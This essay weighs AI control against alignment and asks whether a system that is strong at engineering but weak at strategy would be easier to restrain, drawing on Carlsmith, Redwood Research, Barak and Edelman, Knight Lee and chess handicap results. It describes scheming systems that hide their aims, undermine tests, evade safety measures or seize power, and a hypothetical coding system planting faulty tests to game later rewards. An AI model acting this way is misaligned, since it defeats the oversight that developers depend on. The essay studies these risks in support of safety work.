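# Is an AI system that is poor at strategy easier to control, and does that favour control over alignment?

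## What control, alignment and strategic weakness mean

AI control and AI alignment are two ways of keeping an advanced AI system from causing a catastrophe. Control limits what the system can do, whatever its aims, while alignment works on the aims themselves. Suppose a company has a system with uneven abilities. It writes better code than the company's staff but plans badly, misjudging competitors, overlooking how people will react to a decision and losing its way in any project that runs for months. The company wants to use the system for its most sensitive work but cannot tell whether its aims are sound. The company could rely on restraining the system, reasoning that a poor planner is unlikely to find a way round the restraints. Or it could put its effort into making the system's aims trustworthy, so that it depends less on restraints. The right choice depends partly on what "control"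 and "alignment" mean, and writers on the subject have not always used these words in the same way.

### Control and alignment

*Control* means preventing an AI system from causing a catastrophe even if it is misaligned and tries to. *Alignment* means giving a system aims that lead it to try to do what its developers intend and not try to cause harm. Both guard against *scheming*, in which a misaligned system deliberately and secretly pursues its own aims against its developers. A scheming system would behave well in tests, hide its aims and undermine experiments that might expose it.

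In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) gives the usual explanation of why an AI system would seek power. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objectives has a reason to gain power and to keep people from taking it away, even without malice. Carlsmith notes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, whereas a system of this kind would work against the people who tried to stop it.

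The current contrast between control and alignment comes from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2024. The paper compares control to security at a careful company, which cannot make sure that every employee is honest and so sets up safeguards to stay safe even if some are not. Hiring honest people corresponds to alignment, and the safeguards against dishonest ones correspond to control. A scheming system can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

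Redwood Research uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean making sure that a system is not scheming. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses it more widely, to mean that a system pursues the objectives a given party intends. A system that openly pursues the wrong objective is misaligned in the wider sense but is not scheming. The paper treats alignment with the developers as sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safety measures might also control a misaligned system.

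"Control" also has a wider sense, which official documents mostly use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment among the possible causes. In that usage, alignment is one of the means of staying in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises much of this literature for discussing how people might lose control without defining control. Redwood Research's sense is narrower and easier to work with. It describes a relation between a set of safety measures and a particular system's abilities. Measures that hold one system may therefore fail against a more capable one, which is why the system's skill at strategy is relevant.

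### Two factors of one risk

Redwood Research has since put the distinction as a split of the risk into two probabilities. Multiplied together, they give the chance of a catastrophe through scheming:

risk = P(system schemes) × P(catastrophe, given that it schemes)

Alignment lowers the chance that the system schemes, while control lowers the chance of a catastrophe if it does. In an invented example, a system has a 1 in 5 chance of scheming and a 1 in 4 chance of causing a catastrophe if it schemes, so the overall risk is 1 in 20. Control measures that cut the 1 in 4 chance to 1 in 10 would lower the overall risk to 1 in 50. Alignment work that halves the chance of scheming would instead lower it to 1 in 40, and doing both would lower it to 1 in 100.

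Because the two chances multiply, the value of reducing either one depends on the size of the other and on how high the risk was before the work began. Suppose the system plans so badly that, even without research on control, a scheme would succeed only once in a hundred times. The risk then starts at 1 in 500. Control is very likely to hold in this case, but it makes little difference because the risk was already low. The same fact about a system can therefore make control more likely to hold and reduce how much it helps.

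Redwood Research argues that the chance of catastrophe given scheming is much easier to estimate than the chance of scheming, because it depends on the system's capabilities, which developers can test. Good behaviour is weak evidence about whether a system schemes, since a schemer would behave well too. Even so, the group expects large errors. If tests indicate that the chance of catastrophe given scheming is below 1%, it thinks the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the tests can go wrong.

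*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly separates the capabilities that would let a system undermine control from its propensity to use them. This division matches the formula only loosely, because capability belongs to the system alone, while the chance of a catastrophe given scheming also depends on the measures around it.

The formula also omits the risk that a system contributes to a catastrophe without scheming, for instance by giving bad advice in good faith on a question where people cannot check the answer. This risk is a further term in the total, and control in the narrow sense does little to reduce it.

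Safety measures don't divide neatly between the two factors either. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes work on a system's motivations from work on its options, much as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in 2014, and argues that most everyday safety combines the two. Societies prevent crime, for example, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith also describes an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for about $10 million, with an even chance of success. Her choice depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid prison.

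If the company tightens its audits, a theft becomes less likely to succeed, which corresponds to control. But the employee also becomes less likely to try, although her values haven't changed. Similarly, if an AI system weighs its chances, a measure meant to make its schemes fail could also make it scheme less often. Conversely, a system with a strong aversion to deceiving people has fewer workable schemes open to it, even if some of its other aims are bad. "Control" and "alignment" are best understood as describing a measure's main effect.

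### Strategy and engineering

*Engineering ability* is skill at producing work that others can judge soon after it is made, such as code, proofs and designs. For example, a programmer who repairs a payroll program can run last month's figures through it and see within minutes whether the totals agree.

*Strategic ability* is skill at choosing long-term plans when people and events will respond in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a shopkeeper decides whether to open a second branch, knowing that the rival across the street may cut prices in response. A party leader decides whether to enter a coalition and learns what voters thought of it at an election three years later. Even after seeing the results, neither can be sure how much was due to luck rather than judgement.

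Engineering and strategy are more often parts of the same task than the work of separate professions. Building a railway takes a great deal of engineering, and getting it approved by landowners and several governments takes strategy. Games are harder to classify. The Go program AlphaGo plans against an opponent who responds, and Carlsmith counts it as a genuine planner. But the rules of Go never change and every game has a clear result within hours, so a program can learn from enormous numbers of games. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence of skill at plans that take years and involve people who don't follow the rules.

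Carlsmith's 2021 report lists engineering and strategy separately among the tasks that give real power to whoever does them very well, along with scientific research, hacking and persuasion. He calls a system "advanced" if it outperforms the best people at some set of these tasks, not necessarily all of them, so a system that is brilliant at engineering but poor at strategy could qualify. Strategic weakness may make a system easier to restrain, but the system could still do harm.

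### Awareness without skill

The same report also defines *strategic awareness*, which is easy to confuse with strategic ability. For Carlsmith, a system has strategic awareness if the models of the world it uses in planning represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, he asks whether those models could be used to answer certain questions about as well as a human could answer them, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and it counts only if the system draws on it when planning. A language model that can write a good essay about power, but whose behaviour is not guided by plans, does not have it in the full sense.

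Strategic awareness means seeing what power would be useful for, while strategic ability includes the much harder task of working out how to get it. For example, most people know what a million pounds would do for them, but few could draw up a workable plan for making it.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay separates several conditions that a system must meet before it makes a serious bid for power, and an aware system can fail to meet any of them. It may overlook the plan that would serve it best; Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. It may choose a plan and fail to carry it through, like someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. One can also add misjudgement, where the system thinks of the plan and sticks to it but is wrong about how people will respond.

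Poor strategy can lower either the chance that a system schemes or the chance that its scheming ends in catastrophe. The first happens when the system never thinks of a scheme, while a system that thinks of one and bungles it lowers only the second. Redwood Research relies on the first effect for less capable models, and regards some, such as GPT-4, as too limited to be plausible schemers. Carlsmith is uneasy about relying on a highly capable system to miss such plans, since safety then depends on the system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards. The most important case for control is a system with enough awareness to have a reason to scheme but too little skill to do it well.

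### Which systems, and weaker than whom

A system's *capability profile* is how strong it is at each kind of task. Profiles can be very uneven, and current training methods give some reason to expect this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for answers the developer can verify as correct, mainly in mathematics and code. It also reports significant progress by systems trained to reason step by step in formal fields, where each step can be checked. Far fewer answers to strategic questions can be verified in this way.

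*Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In another 2025 essay, Carlsmith defines it as AI far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible, which excludes games like noughts and crosses. Strategy is one of those tasks, so a superintelligence cannot be a poor strategist, and any case for controlling poor strategists concerns the systems that come before it.

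The systems that matter most here are *early transformative AI*, the first systems able to greatly change the risk from later systems while still well short of superintelligence. The older phrase "transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The narrower term concerns only the effect on later risk. It follows Redwood Research's "transformatively useful" AI, meaning systems that could substantially reduce the danger from their successors, for example by speeding up safety research. Redwood Research claims that control could work for such systems but says it will not work for arbitrarily powerful ones. Carlsmith also puts much of his hope in these intermediate systems. He thinks their abilities may be "lopsided", but warns that they will probably be strongly superhuman in some important fields.

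"Weak at strategy" can mean two things. A system may be worse at strategy than the people who oversee it, or it may be worse at strategy than at engineering but still plan better than any general or chief executive. These systems pose very different problems, even though both are better at engineering than at strategy.

If the system is a worse strategist than people, its overseers can hope to foresee what it will try. Redwood Research's method of testing control needs human testers who are at least as good as the system at finding ways past the safety measures. Such testers are easier to find when the system is poor at strategy, but the system may still outdo them, since some of those ways may be technical flaws that a superb engineer would spot first. If the system's strategy is weak only compared with its own engineering, people have no such advantage. For the same amount of useful engineering,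 it is still less dangerous than a system whose strategy is as strong as its engineering. That may be a good reason to prefer it to the more balanced system, though it is weak evidence that restraints will hold.

In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Knight Lee (2024) claimed that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, might be very good at engineering and bad at strategy. If so, Lee argued, control would have a better chance of working than its critics assume.

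## 2014 to 2023: Would machines be better strategists than people?

Lee's claim is part of an older dispute about whether AI systems would plan better than people, much of which goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divided safety methods into two groups. *Capability control* limits what a system can do, for instance by confining it, giving it incentives to behave, holding back some of its abilities or setting tripwires that shut it down. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals. The division roughly matches the later one between control and alignment. Bostrom expected capability control to be only a temporary, supporting measure, because he was writing about superintelligence and did not think people could confine such a system for ever.

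### From engineering to strategy

Bostrom also listed six "cognitive superpowers", tasks that would give an AI system great power if it were far better at them than people. They are hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation, strategizing and intelligence amplification. In intelligence amplification, a system improves AI systems, including itself.

A system would not need all six at the start. Bostrom singled out intelligence amplification because he thought a system could use it to gain the rest. Suppose a system is superb at AI research but naive about politics. It can design a better version of itself, which is also a better researcher and can make further improvements. After enough rounds, the system can build in whatever it lacks, including political judgement. On this view, a system that is good at engineering would be bad at strategy only temporarily,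 because AI research is largely engineering.

The argument assumes that self-improvement can go on long enough, and that better design can produce much better strategy. Critics disputed both assumptions.

### The case for a ceiling on strategy

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave a detailed reply in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They assumed that someone will build a system far better than people in many fields, and they expected AI to surpass people at software engineering and hacking. But they doubted that such a system would also be a much better strategist.

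They start from the difference between engineering and strategy, and draw a matching one between short-term and long-term goals. By their definition, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal. The goal is long-term if reaching it takes planning on the scale needed for a world takeover, over long periods and among very many other agents. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return and winning a game of chess are short-term goals, while raising a company's value over the next ten years is a long-term one. A system with only short-term goals can still drive cars or trade shares, so it may be both active and powerful.

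Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses hold:

1. Someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AI with long-term goals is powerful.

Barak and Edelman accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. The second matters because a misaligned system would face people who use short-term AI for coding, design and defence. They picture two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other with AI in every post. If the all-AI firm has no great advantage over the human-led one, an AI with long-term goals has no great advantage over humanity.

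Their main reason for expecting no great advantage is that companies, economies and countries are hard to predict for everyone. They call such systems "chaotic", in the loose sense that small differences at the start grow into large ones later. A little mathematics shows why skill then brings diminishing returns. If a forecaster's initial error is *e*, the error doubles every *d* days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for

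*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days.

If the error doubles every three days, a rival who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can forecast about ten doublings, or one month, further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds another month. Barak and Edelman argue that beyond that horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises concentrating on questions of middling difficulty because effort is wasted on very easy or hopeless ones.

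The argument is sound for forecasting, but a strategist can often manage without a long forecast. A sailor who cannot predict next week's wind still reaches port by correcting course every hour, and a better sailor gets there sooner. Unpredictability rules out plans that depend on a long chain of foreseen moves, but it hinders a planner much less if that planner keeps its options open, reacts faster than its rivals and collects many small advantages. One reader also replied to Barak and Edelman that their case has to hold for every plan beyond human reach, because an AI would need to find only one that worked.

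Barak and Edelman draw the same contrast between deep plans and measurable steps when they compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains it in terms that people can check. People then decide and see what happens. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through a vast tree of replies. The firm benefits only if it follows the strategy blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one. They accept that a machine might have a superhuman "gut feeling" for business that it could not explain, but they found nothing in the successes of deep learning to support the idea.

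Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI trained on short tasks has no reason to develop long-term goals. They give the example of a system that writes software and is rewarded whenever its code passes the tests. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own later work. It could gain by planting a faulty test now, accepting one failure so that its later code passes easily. They expect it not to, because training rewarded each task separately rather than the total across tasks. If they are right, short-term training makes a system less likely to scheme, however skilled it is. They concede in a footnote that such training might still produce long-term goals by accident. The argument weakens as training tasks get longer, because the objective then covers more of the future.

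They use scaling laws to challenge Bostrom's argument that an AI system skilled at AI research could gain every other power. Scaling laws are the regular relations between a system's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If most progress comes from larger computers, a system cannot improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more hardware, which is slower and more visible.

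Barak and Edelman claim that no person or machine can be very much better at strategy than a competent person with good tools, though they don't claim that machines will be worse than people. That helps control, since human overseers would already be close to the best possible level of strategy. But finding technical flaws in the restraints is engineering, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at that. They answer that defenders will have the same tools and could use them to build far more systems with mathematically provable security.

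This leads them to recommend more AI safety research on prevention, which also protects against human criminals. Prevention is one of three ways they say societies deal with bad actors. It puts locks on doors, while deterrence makes the penalty outweigh the gain, and alignment teaches people not to want to do harm. They thought safety researchers had concentrated on alignment because those researchers expected AI to be too powerful for the other two. Prevention is another name for control. Deterrence, like the audits in Carlsmith's example of the tempted employee, works mainly by making an attempt less attractive.

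### What the Swedish scores can support

Barak and Edelman cited a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues as evidence that intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy. The army had tested the men's cognitive ability when it examined them. The average scores for some occupations were as follows.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
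|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Assuming scores follow a normal curve, the average chief executive of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Large firms pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, so they could presumably hire cleverer executives if that were worthwhile.

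The figures show that Swedish firms did not choose their leaders mainly by this kind of ability, but not how much it helps a leader once in the job. Finding that out would require comparing cleverer and less clever chief executives at similar firms. Entry to medicine depends heavily on examinations, which select for much the same ability as the army's test, whereas firms also look for energy, experience and judgement of character. A firm that wants all of these in one person cannot insist on the top 0.1% in any of them, even if each matters a great deal.

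The table also contains some evidence that extra intelligence does help strategists. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, and larger firms presumably require more strategy. Other causes, such as education or family background, could explain the pattern.

The greatest difficulty is applying findings about people to machines. The scores cover differences of about one standard deviation between groups of men, so they provide very little evidence about a system that could read every document in a company, consider thousands of options and never tire. Barak and Edelman's conclusion may still be right, but it depends much more on the argument about prediction than on the Swedish data.

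### Skill against a head start

Deep planning clearly helps in chess, and players of unequal strength have long evened their games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. These handicap games measure how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given difference in skill. Control similarly gives people a large advantage at the start and relies on it to restrain a system that may be cleverer than they are.

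Chess ratings make the comparison exact. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. The international chess federation, FIDE, rates ordinary masters at around 2200 to 2400 and the best players in the world at a little over 2800.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous physicist titotal challenged a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity's chances against a superior AI to an amateur's chances against a grandmaster. titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, played Stockfish, an engine rated about 3550. The Elo rating formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal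 won nine games out of ten. When it started without both bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without one rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

The rook result is odd, because players count a rook as worth only slightly less than two bishops. titotal explained that a rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game, so the two sides are effectively level for most of the opening. Stockfish had usually won back the difference before the extra rook came into play. An advantage matters only if it can be used at the stage when the contest is decided. In the same essay, titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. By analogy, the value of restraints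 on an AI depends on how well the people in charge can use them.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves as if the other side will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every line as lost, so it does not set the traps a grandmaster would set for a beginner. Some suggested that an engine trained against fallible opponents would do far better.

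Such engines now exist. When developers at Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, first tried their ordinary networks at large handicaps, the quality of play fell quickly. The project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that a network without its bishops seemed to play as if it still had them. The developers then trained networks specially for handicap play. A person now needs a very high rating to score evenly against the resulting programs, as the project's estimates below show.

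| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Rating needed for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | 2550 (Lichess) |
| Queen, against an opponent without one knight | 3 to 5 minutes, plus 2 or 3 seconds a move | about 2800 (Lichess) |
| Rook | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | 3050 (Lichess) |
| Knight | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | 3200 (Lichess) |
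| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400 (FIDE) |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600 (FIDE) |

Ratings on the chess website Lichess run higher than FIDE's at this level. Kaufman, who works on the project, made the estimates for five-minute games in March 2025. He thought a typical international master would come out ahead when Leela starts without its queen, but a typical FIDE master would not. titotal would not get the same result against Leela.

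Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest that partly underlies the estimates for slow games. Seventeen players, rated from 1900 to 2463, played 31 games for prize money against Leela, which started without a rook. They had 90 minutes each, plus extra time for every move. Leela moved quickly and played up to a dozen games at once on one computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it matched a strong engine's choices almost perfectly. By comparing these games with fast ones against top grandmasters, the project estimated that more time to think improved people's performance by about 600 rating points.

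The Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games with a queen against a knight. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Several other grandmasters failed.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, sorts a much larger set of public games by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating. Its author thinks the results overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start winning move to a harder setting while those who keep losing stay, and many players copy Leela's quick pace and play worse than usual. The smaller set of Jerusalem games is better evidence.

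Leela still loses when its handicap is very large. A reader of the post who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela then had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. This gives some support to control, since cutting a system's options may reduce the value of its skill more than the lost material alone would suggest.

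In control, however, an even score would be a disaster. If overseers must hold their opponent to one success in a thousand attempts, then by the Elo formula they need to be about 1,200 points stronger than the level at which they break even. In a slow game against Leela playing without a rook, that means a rating of about 3600, far above any human player. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but it shows that a safety measure must give people much more than an even chance.

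A real conflict also differs from chess in ways that mostly help the cleverer side. In chess, both players see the whole board, know that they are opponents and take turns. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* pointed out that a capable AI would hide its intentions, find allies and avoid an open fight until it had gathered resources, and that it could act many times while people decided on one reply. Other differences help the people. Leela learned its tricks from a great many games that it could lose without consequence, while a system that tries to escape and fails may not get a second attempt. People can also use AI on their own side, as Barak and Edelman stressed, whereas the players in these games had no help.

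The most important difference for Lee's claim is that Leela is a superb strategist within its game, so the chess results concern a stronger planner with fewer resources. A system that plans worse than its overseers would be at a disadvantage in both planning and resources, unless its engineering skill gave it some other way to win. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* largely agrees with supporters of control about how likely near-human systems are to escape, and doubts control for reasons unrelated to this kind of contest.

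### Flaws outside the training

Stockfish's trouble with handicaps fits a broader argument that the same physicist had made in other essays. All people have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs, so the first general AI will very probably have flaws too. Developers will remove the flaws that interfere with the system's intended work but leave many others in place. The world chess champion Bobby Fischer believed absurd conspiracy theories, which did not harm his chess. Similarly, a system built to design factories might be hopeless at international politics because nobody has tested it on that subject.

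The physicist argued that taking over the world would require many such untested skills, and that a plan with several difficult steps fails if the system is bad at any one of them. There is no set of examples from which a system could learn to run a secret worldwide conspiracy. The physicist therefore expected a wide gap between being able to attempt a takeover and being able to succeed, and expected many early systems to fall within it.

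Some readers replied that developers will train systems in much of the skill a takeover requires, because companies will pay for it. Firms want help with long-range planning, negotiation, computer security and managing large organisations. The skills for these tasks overlap with those for seizing power far more than skill at chess overlaps with skill at judging conspiracy theories. One critic added that general-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, as they had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

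The history of Leela partly supports both sides. An engine far stronger than any human played badly in positions only slightly outside its training, as we would expect from the argument about flaws. But within a few years a small group of enthusiasts had removed the weakness through training, simply because they wanted an engine that played handicap chess well. Firms may want strategic skill just as much, and they have far more money to spend on getting it.

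One answer was that abilities may remain spread among specialised systems. If a firm used one AI to plan, another to write code and a third to negotiate, even a very good specialist would lack the abilities it needed to take over alone. This is less reassuring if the specialists work together, or if one general system becomes better than people at every task without being the best AI at any of them.

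Other critics thought that a flawed system might know its own flaws. It could then avoid plans that required skills it lacked, or wait until it had learned them. The physicist answered that waiting is also risky, because a more capable AI with different aims might arrive first. A system might therefore act early despite its weaknesses. How long it can wait depends on the pace of AI development and on how closely people are watching, neither of which is determined by its skill at strategy.

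Commercial demand gives developers a strong reason to fix AI systems' weakness at strategy. It is less certain that they can, because a strategy's results often come too late and depend too much on luck to make good training data.

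## 2024: The argument that a poor strategist is easier to control

In December 2024, Knight Lee argued that if developers cannot grade long-range decisions in time to train on them, they may produce a system that builds better than people before one that plans better than people. Lee thought such a system would be easier to control than critics assumed. Redwood Research had already presented control as an approach in its own right earlier that year, and its case did not depend on AI being bad at strategy.

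### Measuring ability instead of aims

Most people worried about an AI takeover had considered control and rejected it, because they expected powerful systems to be numerous, work together and look for ways round any safeguard. Redwood Research accepted these concerns but argued that a careful developer could still control early transformative AI without a scientific breakthrough.

Its main reason is that judging control requires knowing only what a system can do, not what it wants. It splits the risk into two chances for the same reason. Measuring ability has its own difficulties, since a schemer might do badly on purpose. Redwood Research thinks the task is about as hard as judging a company's security against human attackers.

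Daniel Filan (2024) discussed the comparison with two of the group's researchers in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt pointed out that people working on alignment often don't know whether a measure helps or harms. Better feedback in training, for example, might make a model more or less likely to work against its developers. Filan compared control to asking whether someone can break through a wall, and alignment to asking how a neural network encodes desires.

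Redwood Research recommended investing at least about as much in control as in alignment. It regards control as a temporary measure, because the most capable systems will eventually be too far ahead of the people and weaker AI systems that check them. Until then, the controlled systems would do research. Suppose a laboratory's research programme would take 30 years without AI. A system that made research 30 times faster would finish it in one year, plus perhaps three months to set up the safety measures. A far more dangerous system that made research 3,000 times faster would finish it in days, but the laboratory would still need the three months, so it would save only about a year.

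The group expected early transformative AI to be able to make complicated plans and have a capability profile not wildly different from a person's. It thought extreme skill would defeat control only in a few fields, mainly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. Extreme skill at Go, for example, would do no harm. Lee expected a much more uneven profile. Such a system would probably be less dangerous at persuasion, which depends on judging people, but could be more dangerous at hacking, which is largely engineering.

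### Lee's argument step by step

Lee mostly uses the word "wisdom" for skill at long-range decisions. The argument has five steps.

1. The only way to grade a long-range decision is to let someone make it, wait for years and see whether it advanced their goals.
2. Developers do not understand how their systems work inside. They can still train them to do well, but generally only at tasks where they can grade the results.
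3. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, which mattered greatly for survival. It did much less for engineering ability, which mattered less.
4. The first AGI may therefore be better than people at engineering but worse at strategy.
5. Control is then more likely to work, which counts against the assumption that it is far less useful than alignment.

Lee argues that evolution did little to favour engineering ability, even though tools were useful to early humans, because someone had to invent the spear only once and everyone else could copy it. A hunter who wanted a better spear gained more from practice at chipping stone than from the ability to design a jumbo jet. Lee compares engineering to mental arithmetic. By some estimates the brain has more computing power than a machine doing a quadrillion calculations a second, yet few people can add 3,141,593 and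 2,718,282 in their heads. People may be nearly as inefficient at engineering without realising it, because every other animal is worse.

Pocket calculators show how bad people are at arithmetic, but when Lee wrote, there was nothing comparable to measure people against in engineering as a whole. The claim about judgement is also too broad. Evolution favoured people who survived and raised children in small groups. It could not select for skill at running a government or winning a ten-year price war, because neither existed. People's inherited advantage is therefore probably greatest in sensing danger and reading other people, and smaller in large-scale strategy.

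Lee also makes an exception to the second step for decisions that fall below the human level, which developers can correct. A trainer doesn't need to wait ten years to see that a plan is foolish. But if trainers can remove every mistake they recognise, training should bring a system to roughly their own level. The argument then implies only that an AI will be no better than people at strategy. That is less reassuring than if it were much worse, because overseers would face an opponent about as good as themselves.

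### Learning from other people's decisions

Seth Herd disputed the first step in a reply to the post on LessWrong. He argued that people don't learn judgement mainly from the results of their own decisions either, since few generals fight more than one or two wars and few founders start more than a handful of companies. According to Herd, people learn by paying close attention to stories of others who succeeded or failed. An AI system can read the same stories, and in some ways it can learn from them faster.

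Herd agreed that people have an advantage in judgement, but attributed it to an evolved sense of danger. A designed and trained system might lack this sense and have serious blind spots. But Herd argued that more thought can substitute for talent, so such a system could still work out the danger by reasoning carefully. Lee had already allowed, similarly, that an AI with ordinary intuitions might make superhuman decisions, because it could spend much longer considering what it might regret and would be less prone to overconfidence caused by ego.

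Herd also doubted the other half of the argument, because engineering is only partly mathematics and also takes creative thought and knowledge of materials and chemistry. Herd thought people and early AGI would be about equally good at engineering, and expected AI to overtake people fairly quickly in every field.

Lee conceded that the AI of 2024 seemed equally poor at engineering and wisdom, and instead made the more modest claim that AI is unlikely to overtake people at both at exactly the same time. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which comes first and how long the gap lasts. A one-month gap would hardly help anyone trying to control the system, while a five-year gap might cover the whole period in which control is needed.

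Lee doubted that learning from other people's experience, as Herd had suggested, would help an AI much. People mostly pass on stories that are surprising or that confirm what they already believe, and they leave out or distort important details. Someone without good judgement can therefore study many stories and still form a false picture of the world. Lee guessed that decades of such study might make an unwise person one standard deviation wiser, which on a normal curve would move someone from the middle of the population to about the top sixth. Lee stressed that this was a guess, and it concerns people, who have one lifetime to study and cannot retrain themselves on thousands of graded examples.

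### Training on results that come late

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a more general version of Lee's first two steps. It claims that the more easily people can verify a task's results, the easier it is to train AI on that task, and it lists five conditions that help. These conditions separate engineering from strategy fairly well when applied to the payroll program and the shopkeeper's second branch.

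| Condition | Repairing a payroll program | Opening a second shop |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Yes, the totals must be right | Partly, since profit and growth can conflict |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Checkers can test many attempts at once | Yes | No, the shopkeeper can try only once |
| The result closely reflects the quality of the work | Yes | No, luck plays a large part |
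| Checkers can rank attempts on a scale | Yes, by the number of correct entries | Yes, by profit |

Luck makes the delay much worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ordinary strategist's decisions succeed half the time and a good strategist's succeed 60% of the time. An observer wants only a 5% chance of mistaking an ordinary strategist for a good one, and an 80% chance of recognising a good one. The number of results needed is about

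((1.64 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 150.

Here 1.64 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the two chances, 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single result for each strategist, and 0.10 is the difference between their success rates. If each decision takes three years to play out, a firm making one at a time would need about 450 years to get 150 results, whereas a programmer can run 150 tests in seconds.

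The essay predicts a "jagged edge" in which AI is much better at tasks that people can easily verify, which supports Lee's claim about engineering. But the essay adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing the answers in advance, as teachers do with an answer key. For long-range decisions, history might be the answer key, which is close to what Herd had in mind.

Several groups have tried this with forecasting. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on 5,120 questions about politics, the economy and companies. The events were already over, but the model saw only news from before a set date and had to give a probability. The training then rewarded it according to what had happened, so nobody had to wait. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score,

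(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model averaged 0.247 before this training and 0.179 after it. A related model about seven times as large, without the training, averaged 0.211.

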